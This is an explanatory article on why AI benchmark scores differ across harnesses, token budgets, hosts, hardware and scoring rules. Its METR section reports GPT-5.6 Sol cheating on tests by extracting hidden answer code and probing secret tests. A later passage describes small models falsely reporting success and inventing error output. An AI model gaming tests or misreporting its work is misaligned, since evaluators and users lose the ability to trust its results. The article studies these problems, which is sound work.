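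In the bottom row, where effort was set to none, Astra still scored 61.5 points higher in the Provider Adapter. Astra presumably produces little or no hidden reasoning at that setting, which leaves little for a harness to retain. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the conversation, probably accounts for most of the gain there. ARC Prize cannot determine this from these runs, because it didn't test the two features separately and cannot see the reasoning state that OpenAI's API preserves.

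### Which figures can be compared

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the error and admits that the outlet had made it too. Arranging the official semi-private scores by model and harness makes the problem visible:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
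| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The 7.8% and 99.9% scores come from different models and different harnesses. In the first column of the table, which compares the models under the same conditions, Astra leads by 54.9 points. The bottom row shows the effect of the harness on a single model, which is 37.2 points at the best effort level in each harness.

These two steps add up to the full 92.1 points, but this is not the only way to divide the credit. With a Provider Adapter score for Sol, one could change the harness first and the model second, and the two contributions might be very different from those above. OpenAI's 38.3% can't replace that missing score because it comes from the public games.

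Opus 5's official 30.16% belongs with the Standard scores. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only a run at high effort. Astra's 54.8% at high effort is therefore a closer match than its 62.7%. However, the two companies may mean different things by "high", and the question about the older API is still unresolved.

### The near-perfect scores for Opus 5

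Several outside teams have reported far higher scores for Opus 5 in their own harnesses. NVIDIA reports 100% with AVO, an agent system it first used to speed up programs for its chips. The system keeps a persistent memory, and a supervisor redirects the agent when it gets stuck. AVO finished all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler design, in which Opus 5 searches a log of the game and writes scripts to analyse it. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

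Both scores come from the public games. NVIDIA used ARC Prize's official scorecard, which is good evidence that the reported moves and score calculation are accurate, but it doesn't show what the builders knew about the games. Strands Agents doesn't mention any outside check of its score. ARC Prize treats public-game scores on its community leaderboard as self-reported and doesn't normally verify them.

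Neither team describes giving Opus 5 the rules of particular games, and NVIDIA states that the agent received neither rules nor goals. But both harnesses draw on earlier ARC-AGI-3 work. NVIDIA took parts of its interface from VISTA, another harness for the benchmark, and Strands Agents built on PRO-LONG, whose developers had helped ARC Prize test the benchmark before launch. The public games had also been online for months before Opus 5 was released, so its training data could have included material about them.

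Knowledge of the games can raise a model's score substantially. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment by the software company Agno in which Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 37.33% on its own and 96.42% with notes that GPT-5.6 had written while playing the same games. As an extreme demonstration, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

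This doesn't mean that Opus 5 merely recalled solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes task-specific overfitting, where builders know the games in the test, from domain-specific overfitting, where they design for games of this type. The NVIDIA and Strands designs seem closer to the second kind, and some of the gain would probably carry over to hidden games. *Schema* (2026) compared the official harness, ordinary coding agents and its own harness, all with the same base model. It concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to do so. It also used the public games, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to hidden ones.

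The rise from 30% to 100% therefore doesn't measure how much these harnesses add. NVIDIA presents the result as that rise in the subtitle of its post, but warns in the text that the runs differ in reasoning setting, agent system and evaluation setup. Strands Agents makes the same comparison without the warning. Running Opus 5 in either harness on the semi-private games would be much more informative.

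### The case for each harness

ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms. Every model gets all the information needed to solve each game, and the model alone decides what to write in its notes. A company with better summarising software than another therefore gets no advantage. Researchers can also read the notes to see how a model represents a game. In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves.

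The Standard harness can also still distinguish between strong models. Astra's Provider Adapter scores are all between 96.7% and 99.9%, so a better model could hardly improve on them. A score of 62.7% shows that the minimal interface doesn't make the games impossible.

OpenAI's best argument is that its models never learned to work without their earlier reasoning. It trains them to reason privately, keep that reasoning and summarise a conversation when it grows too long, and it deploys them the same way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Users of these products never encounter a model whose reasoning is discarded after every move, as it is in this test. OpenAI advises outside developers to move from its older API and turn retention on, so some of them may still be discarding the reasoning by accident.

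The comparison with humans also favours OpenAI. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, which a model in the Standard harness can't do unless it has written the thought down. ARC Prize points out that the testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, which is a fair reason to keep such tools out of the main test.

A shared minimal interface therefore removes differences between companies' software but does not fully isolate the model. It favours models that put their conclusions into visible notes over those trained to keep replies short. Writing such notes may matter for general intelligence, as ARC Prize believes, but it is only part of what people usually mean by a model's ability to learn a game. The Provider Adapter seems the better test of that broader ability, as long as its features don't help with the games themselves.

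Retained reasoning and compaction meet that condition. They work the same way in a coding job or a long conversation, and neither refers to grids or levels. Astra's 99.9% on hidden games makes it unlikely that the harness supplied the answers. A harness that replays human moves fails the condition because it would be useless on any other game.

Many designs fall in between. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* notes that a harness can present a game as raw images, symbols, a summary of objects or a list of changes since the last move. A list of changes might help in many settings, but a summary of objects already shows which cells belong together, and working that out is part of the puzzle. Retrodict, a community harness with a self-reported score of 99.9%, makes the model check each proposed rule against the recorded history before it acts. This is sound scientific practice, and it also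 suits these games very well.

General tools don't guarantee a high score either. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent program, and gave it memory and code execution, but it scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. The strongest models had not yet appeared, so a weaker model may explain much of the low score.

The boundary between harness and model is also changing. ARC Prize predicted in its paper that developers would build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own services, as OpenAI did when it turned step-by-step reasoning from a prompting technique into a feature of its o1 model. Retained reasoning and compaction now run on the developer's side of the API, so customers may see them as part of the model.

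### Changes to ARC Prize's rules

In the April paper, ARC Prize said that its official leaderboard would not use a harness. Its *Official Testing Policy* now defines both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize promises to report their results separately and label them clearly. Models still get no extra tools by default, and ARC Prize says it will declare any exception. Outside teams can seek verification on the semi-private games if they publish their full solution and keep its running costs within $10,000.

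ARC Prize doesn't fully follow the policy. The $10,000 cap also applies to ARC Prize's own semi-private runs, but each of Astra's twelve runs cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize's *Results* also gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without naming the harness. In November 2026 it listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same column lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter result, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, its Standard score.

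## Token budgets, serving conditions and scoring rules

Two testers who run the same model in the same harness can still publish different scores. One of them may allow ten times as many tokens, reach the model through another company's servers, give the agent a machine with less memory, or award points for partly completed work. Readers often can't check for these differences. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 papers, announcements and leaderboards, of which 42 don't state a token budget and 34 don't state the number of runs per task.

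### How scores rise with the token budget

McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI also measured the effect of the token budget. In their main experiment, they ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one plain ReAct harness. They used Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a second model grades against doctors' criteria). For two cybersecurity tests, they reused earlier AISI runs on a partly different set of models. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a small system and find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

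Token caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run. When the context grew too long, the harness summarised the older parts. The model could revise and resubmit its answers, and in half of the main runs the harness showed the model whether each answer was correct.

One long run is enough to draw a whole curve. If a run first reaches the right answer after 3 million tokens, it counts as a failure at every smaller budget and as a success at every larger one. The score at budget t is the average over N runs:

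S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × [κᵢ ≤ t]

Here sᵢ is the best score that run i reached, κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used by then, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The curve can never fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one. This gives generous credit to a model that had no way to identify its right answers. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or the last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

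The table gives the average gain between the largest budget that testers usually allow and the cap in this experiment:

| | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
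| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little left to gain. The table doesn't really support this for Terminal-Bench, because its budget grew by only 37%, while the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold. Per tenfold increase in budget, Terminal-Bench gained about 9 points, Humanity's Last Exam about 6, SWE-bench Pro about 1, and HealthBench practically nothing. A further tenfold increase may not add another 9 points on Terminal-Bench.

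The starting point also explains why AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports a much larger gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. One million is near the bottom of the range that Terminal-Bench testers use, whereas the table starts from the top of that range.

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six were still improving at the cap, as were all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks. However, a very small gain can count as "still improving", because a curve is classed as flat only if it was rising at the end by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points for the last doubling. Two late successes are enough to exceed that on Terminal-Bench, which had five runs on each of 86 tasks, and one is enough on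 FrontierMath, where the experiment used only 12 problems.

AISI reports that models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some only near 50 million. In a suite of 71 tasks, that is about six that a test with a smaller budget would count as unsolved.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. The link between release date and final score was strong on the capture-the-flag tasks, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, weaker on SWE-bench Pro, and absent on HealthBench. A small fixed budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is. But AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

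### Runs that end at the limit

If a run uses up its budget of 10 million tokens without finding the answer, the tester knows only that the run needed more than 10 million. It might have succeeded with 11 million or a billion, or it might never have succeeded. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The usual example is a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only the minimum time those patients survive.

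Counting censored runs as failures makes the score too low if more tokens would have helped. Leaving them out probably makes it too high, because the remaining runs are mostly on tasks the model could finish quickly.

When a tester reports how runs ended, readers can put limits on the error caused by the token budget. On Terminal-Bench with feedback, 65.8% of runs succeeded, 21.0% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and 13.2% ran out of tokens. With enough tokens, the score would have been between 65.8% and 79.0%, depending on how many of the unfinished runs would have succeeded. On SWE-bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs ran out, so the range is 68.7% to 69.0%. Both ranges count runs stopped for repetition as failures, though some might have recovered under a different stopping rule.

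Token limits cut off the longest tasks first. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need. It found that doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2, with a lot of variation around the trend. The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, was not finished by any model with a budget below 30 million tokens.

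Token budgets have a large effect on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability. For the leading models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon at 80% success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the growth trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so each doubling took about five-eighths as long.

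### Two curves that cross

The token budget can change which of two models scores higher. In a hypothetical comparison, model A scores 30% with 100,000 tokens, 45% with 1 million and 50% with 10 million. Model B uses its first tokens exploring and scores 10%, 40% and 65% at the same budgets. If the scores are plotted against the budget on a logarithmic scale, the curves cross a little below 2 million tokens. A tester who allows 100,000 tokens reports that A leads by 20 points, and one who allows 10 million reports that B leads by 15. Both reports are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them can't tell that the order changes with the budget.

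The figures above are invented, but McFadyen and colleagues found a real case in which the better of two ways to spend the same tokens on the same models depended on the total budget. They compared one long run with ten short ones, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs scored higher once the total reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, they scored higher only above 23 million, presumably because a tenth of a smaller budget runs out before the code works.

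The curves of older and newer models probably cross less often. The newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets and to score higher at the largest ones, so their curves mostly lie above the older models' curves, with a gap that widens as the budget grows. This is only a tendency, because the main experiment had six models per benchmark.

To place a score on a curve, a reader needs the token limit, the share of runs that reached it, and ideally the score at several smaller budgets, which the tester can calculate from the same runs. The tester also has to specify which tokens are counted. An agent's harness sends the context to the model again at every step, so over 100 steps with an average context of 50,000 tokens, the model reads 5 million tokens, even if it writes only 50,000. The tester also needs to report limits on time or steps, since they can end a run long before it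 reaches the token limit.

### The company that serves the model

Anyone can host a model whose weights are public, but some hosts do it better than others. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies and averaged four runs for each. The chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows GLM-4.6 scoring around 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst.

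Most of that gap probably comes from hosting problems rather than how well the model answers science questions. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or shortened answers. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, which it doesn't do for the scores on its own benchmark site. Under that rule, a model that gets 80% of questions right scores 40% if its host loses half of the requests. Results also depended on how requests reached the host. Fireworks was among the best hosts when Epoch AI used its API directly, but it returned errors and cut-off answers through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts.

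A setting that never reaches the model is harder to notice than a lost request, which leaves an error in the log. When Epoch AI used gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting wasn't passed on correctly, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts also did noticeably worse with the new GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3, so launch-week scores deserve extra suspicion.

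The type of API can affect a model's score even when the developer hosts the model itself. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own API format and the standard one that most hosts offer. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API.

The effect of temperature and prompt wording on GPQA-Diamond scores is hard to detect. Popular testing libraries word the question differently and use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1, but the 6-point spread that Epoch AI found for gpt-oss was not statistically significant. An effect of 2 or 3 points could still exist, because a single run on a test this small has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

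A usable report therefore states the host, the route and API type, the date, the sampling settings and the longest answer the host allowed. It should also state how many requests failed and how the tester scored them. A reader could then recalculate the 40% using only the questions the model got to answer.

### The machine the agent works on

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested how much these matter by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of machine resources, with the same harness and tasks. Each task in the benchmark comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. At the strictest level, the system shut down the agent's environment as soon as it exceeded that amount. The most generous level had no limit.

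The score rose by 6 points between the two extremes, but not for the same reason throughout. Between the recommended resources and three times that amount, environment failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score didn't change by more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, environment failures fell by another 1.6 percentage points and the score rose by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, so the rest must come from solutions that work only on a bigger machine.

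On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, the amount of memory available can favour one AI model over another. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory on a small machine before they have written any code. Others do the mathematics with Python's built-in functions and finish on a small or a large machine.

On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect ran in the same direction for several Claude models, but it has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because the API slows down when it is busy, though it has not measured this. It advises distrusting leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. This threshold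 is a rule of thumb from one benchmark, but many of the gaps between leading models would fall below it.

To make two such scores comparable, testers need to publish the resources they guarantee to each task and the point at which the system shuts it down. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0, and gave every task eight hours, which leading models rarely use up. Readers can now tell from its version numbers which results they can still compare. When the first number changes, testers have to run the models again, for example because the tasks or machines changed. When the second changes, they can keep the old runs but must grade them again. When the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

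### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Grading the same runs differently can change the result more than changing the token budget or the machine. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to find the model's time horizon at 50% success. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids, as cheating. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

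METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The values differ so much because the test has few long tasks. METR estimates how a model's success rate declines as tasks get longer, and reports the task length at which it reaches 50% as the model's time horizon. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. If a model passes most of those, its success rate doesn't fall to 50% within the tested range, and the horizon has to be extrapolated. A few disputed attempts can then change it by hundreds of hours.

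The 11.3-hour figure measures what the model achieved within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without one. The 270-hour figure is harder to defend, because finding a leaked answer is a different skill from writing the software. Leaving out the attempts that used shortcuts has the same fault as leaving out censored runs. It removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours.

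METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its competitors mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It also suspects that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the problem might be smaller in another tester's setup. METR's report is a good example for others because it defines cheating, states its standard treatment and gives the result under the alternatives. Reporting the number of cheating attempts on each task would also let readers see which tasks cause the difference.

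### Partial and full credit on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 long office and computer tasks, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on it, while *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of this gap comes from the scoring rule.

*RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas. If sᵢ is the share of the available points that an agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks:

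partial score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ sᵢ

full-credit score = 100 × (1/N) × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1)

An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task scores 96% with partial credit and 0% if only fully completed tasks count.

Opus 4.8's 20.6% is a full-credit score, and its partial-credit score was 54.8%. Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison supports this. That figure, 65.7%, is much closer to Sol's partial-credit score (62.72%) than to its full-credit score (27.34%) on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*. The scoring rule therefore accounts for 34 of the 52 points between Astra and Opus 4.8. The other 18 reflect the models and any other differences between the tests. Steel.dev notes that Astra's result comes from a later release of the benchmark and covers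 only its offline tasks, which number 82 according to *RSIAgent*.

No formula converts one kind of score into the other, as these entries from Snorkel AI's leaderboard show:

| | Full credit | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max effort | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max effort | 39.25% | 69.56% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 33.33% | 73.11% |
| Claude Opus 5, medium effort | 33.01% | 64.85% |

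Opus 5 completed almost the same share of tasks at medium and extra-high effort, but its partial-credit scores differ by 8 points. Muse Spark scores higher than Opus 5 at extra-high effort on full credit but lower on partial credit. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% on full credit and 53.3% on partial credit for its largest model. That model is ahead of Opus 4.8 by less than one task on full credit and slightly behind it on partial credit.

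Epoch AI charts the full-credit score and also reports the partial-credit score. Full credit is closer to what a user wants from an expense report or a booking, where one wrong field can spoil the result. Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress on tasks that no model can yet finish. Testers can publish both without extra runs, since the same runs produce both scores.

Even two full-credit scores may not cover the same tasks. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has two entries for Opus 5 at max effort with the same listed approach, one at 44.33% and the other at 31.43%. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 44.33%, but 43 out of 97 does, so some entries may leave out tasks that failed to run. *RSIAgent* counted a task whose setup failed as zero. In a set of 82 tasks, doing that instead of leaving the task out can lower the score by up to 1.2 points. A report has to state how many tasks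 the score covers and how the tester treated any that could not be graded.

Scores also depend on the grader when it is a language model. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers, then had two stronger models re-mark a sample. GPT-4o-mini had rejected 22 of the 184 answers that both stronger models accepted, and had wrongly accepted only one of more than 2,000 others. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, but with Opus 4.8 as the grader and changes to the tasks and grading. Anthropic would have to regrade the same runs under the official rules to show how much of Fable 5.1's 5-point lead over Astra comes from those changes.

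## How search and specialised tooling raise a small model's score

Reports that a small model has matched a large one often compare different setups. The small model gets hundreds of attempts, a tool built for the task or training on the same kind of task, while the large model's score comes from a single ordinary run. This help can make a small model much more useful. Whether it closes the gap between the models depends on how much the large one would gain from the same help.

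### Repeated attempts

A model that usually fails a task may still succeed now and then, and more attempts give it more chances. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers have to estimate this from n attempts, of which c succeeded. Using c/n in place of p gives results that are too low on average. The unbiased estimator instead works out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains no success, and subtracts that share from 1:

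estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so n must be at least k. With 3 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 89%, compared with 80% from the simple substitution.

Testers apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. Applying it to the average success rate can go badly wrong, as two invented sets of tasks show. A model solves 15% of each set on one attempt, then gets ten attempts at every task:

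| | Perfect checker picks the answer | Random choice among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 15% | 80% | 15% |
| 15% of tasks always solved, the rest never | 15% | 15% |

Extra attempts help only on tasks the model sometimes solves, and only if something can recognise the right answer.

Repeated attempts can raise a model's score, but the size of the gain depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt, and at least one of 250 attempts succeeded on 56%. If every task had been equally hard, about five attempts would have been enough to reach 56%. Across several kinds of task, the share solved often rose roughly in line with the logarithm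 of the number of attempts, so each further gain of the same size required several times as many attempts.

DeepSeek scored 56% with 250 attempts at each task, and Brown and colleagues count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from another system.

### Choosing the right attempt

Someone or something still has to choose among the 250 attempts. A proof checker can do this in formal mathematics, and a good set of tests can do it in software. But an engineer with a new fault report may have no test that recognises the correct repair, and would then get much less than 56%.

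Even a fairly good checker limits the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. On a task with p = 15%, an accepted answer is right 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.085) = 64% of the time, and further attempts cannot raise that figure. With ten attempts the overall success rate is about 59%, because the checker sometimes accepts nothing. On a task with p = 1%, the success rate with the same checker can't exceed about 9%, so a weaker model needs a more reliable checker to reach the same success rate.

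Some systems instead choose an answer by voting. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a puzzle-solving network with only 7 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. Its tests included ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark from the same series as ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. TRM attempts 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, for example with colours swapped or the grid rotated, and takes the most common answer.

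Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, ran a published copy of TRM on 400 puzzles with and without the vote. It scored 40.00% with the vote and 29.25% from a single pass. Voting needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer appears more often than any single wrong one. If the network makes the same mistake on most copies of a puzzle, the vote selects that wrong answer.

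TRM already produces a signal that predicts whether its current answer is correct, and one successor uses this signal to select among many parallel attempts. That successor scores 98.75% on a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 87.4% for the original TRM. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) points out that the highest scores among TRM's successors rely on many parallel attempts, while its own results use one.

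### Splitting the work

A long task can fill a small model's context with material it doesn't need. A harness can reduce this by giving the model one narrow step at a time or by passing a step to another model. For example, a coding agent can pass code searches to WarpGrep, a search assistant that works in its own context, makes up to eight tool calls at once, and returns only the relevant parts of files.

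Zhang and colleagues report that adding WarpGrep put MiniMax 2.5, an open-weight model, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Morph, the company that makes WarpGrep, claims more broadly in its publication *SWE-bench Pro* that the tool lets small open models beat the leading ones.

In Morph's own tests on the 731 public tasks in March 2026, WarpGrep added between 2.1 and 2.2 points to every model's score. If MiniMax and Opus 4.6 both have the tool, the gap between them therefore changes by at most 0.1 points, less than one task. MiniMax could have overtaken Opus 4.6 only if it alone had the tool, or if the two were already practically tied. WarpGrep also cut costs by about 15% for both models, although the MiniMax figure is based on only 18 tasks.

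MiniMax and Opus 4.6 were probably close to begin with, since their developers report scores of 80.2% and 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Every model gained nearly the same amount, which suggests that the effect of a harness does not depend on the model, although Zhang and colleagues treat the reversal as evidence that it does.

A search assistant helps when finding the code is the difficult part, but the main model still has to understand the fault and write the repair. Small models may also lack the skill to split a task. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested a feature that hands parts of a job to separate helpers once the model has written a plan with at least four unfinished items. A 2-billion-parameter model asked to summarise six documents wrote short, generic plans instead of listing the documents, so the feature did not start in any test run. Poor planning may also be why Claude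 Haiku 4.5 did badly on GAIA when it had to plan everything in advance.

### Human knowledge in the harness

If a small model can't organise the work, the harness developers can organise some of it in advance. Mingbird is a harness for small models that run on a personal computer. These models often stop before the required files exist, repeat an action until time runs out, or report success without checking. When the model reports that it has finished, Mingbird compares the model's summary with the files it produced, looks for unfinished items in the plan and runs any tests in the project folder. If a check fails, Mingbird makes the model continue.

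Wang and Huang compared Mingbird with three existing harnesses on 18 tasks of their own, such as cleaning data, fixing bugs and writing reports. Every model made one run per task in each harness, with a limit of 90 minutes, or 180 for the three longest tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and the column headings give the models' sizes in billions of parameters:

| | 2B | 4B | 12B | 35B |
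|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| goose | 0.271 | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| opencode | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.896 |
| agent-mini | 0.247 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.092 |

When both models run in Mingbird, the 35B model scores 0.941 and the 2B model scores 0.821. This 0.12 gap is much smaller than the one in goose or opencode, though Mingbird's scores are also close enough to the maximum to leave little room for a gap. The figures could still be used to support a headline that a 2B model beats a 35B model, by comparing the 2B model's score in Mingbird with the 35B model's 0.679 in goose. The 35B model scores 0.896 in opencode, and its 0.092 in agent-mini reflects a fault in connecting the model to the harness, as most of those runs ended within half a minute. It uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it isn't very large in practice.

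All the harnesses had the same time limits, but with the 2B model, 53 of the 54 runs in the other harnesses stopped within two minutes, and 31 of the 54 scored zero. Developers designed these other harnesses for large cloud models and Unix-style systems, while Wang and Huang ran them with small models on Windows. Much of Mingbird's lead therefore comes from getting the 2B model to start the work and keep going.

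Wang and Huang also measured the contribution of the completion checks on 18 tasks they had not used to develop the harness. With three runs per task, the 2B model scored 0.861 with all the checks on and 0.710 with five of the six off. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.064 to 0.246. Telling the model in the prompt to reread the task and verify its files did not replace the checks, since the instruction did not narrow the gap in any harness by more than chance would explain.

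The advantage shrank on a test that other people had built. In the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, a 4B model scored 0.756 in Mingbird and 0.695 in the benchmark's own simple agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Built-in rules also fail when the situation differs from what the designers expected. Mingbird shortens long command output for small models by keeping only the last 2,500 characters, on the assumption that summaries and errors come last. In one test, the three error lines the model needed were about 4,600 characters from the end. The 2B model made up three plausible error lines instead of saving the output to a file and searching it, as the harness suggests. It averaged 0.35 over three runs, compared with 1.00 without the rule.

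On one bug-fixing task, Mingbird's built-in check ran the same test file as the scorer. When Wang and Huang turned that check off in a later version, the 2B model's score on the task fell from 1.0 to 0.571. They found the same overlap on one other task, but leaving out both tasks doesn't change the ranking of the harnesses. Notes about particular tasks can help even more, as they did for Gemini 3.7 Flash on ARC-AGI-3.

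### Training for one kind of puzzle

TRM gets its ability from training on one kind of puzzle. It keeps a draft answer y and a working memory z, which one small network updates in turn from the puzzle x:

```
repeat 6 times:  z = net(x, y, z)
then:            y = net(y, z)
```

The network runs this cycle three times in each of its 16 improvement steps. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, with two tries per puzzle. In the same table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%, and Grok 4 scored 66.7% and 16.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the work won the competition's first prize for papers.

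The repeated improvement steps add less to the score than one would expect from the design, at least in the published copy of the model that Roye-Azar and colleagues tested. With voting, that copy scored 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% after the last. The repetition may matter more during training, when the network learns to improve its drafts.

Each puzzle's label matters far more. TRM learns a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for every puzzle and every altered copy. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct embeddings with blank or random ones, the score fell from 40% to zero, although the grids were unchanged. They suggest that each embedding may work like a stored program for its puzzle, which the network runs. To learn the embedding, TRM must train on that puzzle's example grids, though not on its answer. A language model can attempt a puzzle it sees for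 the first time in its prompt.

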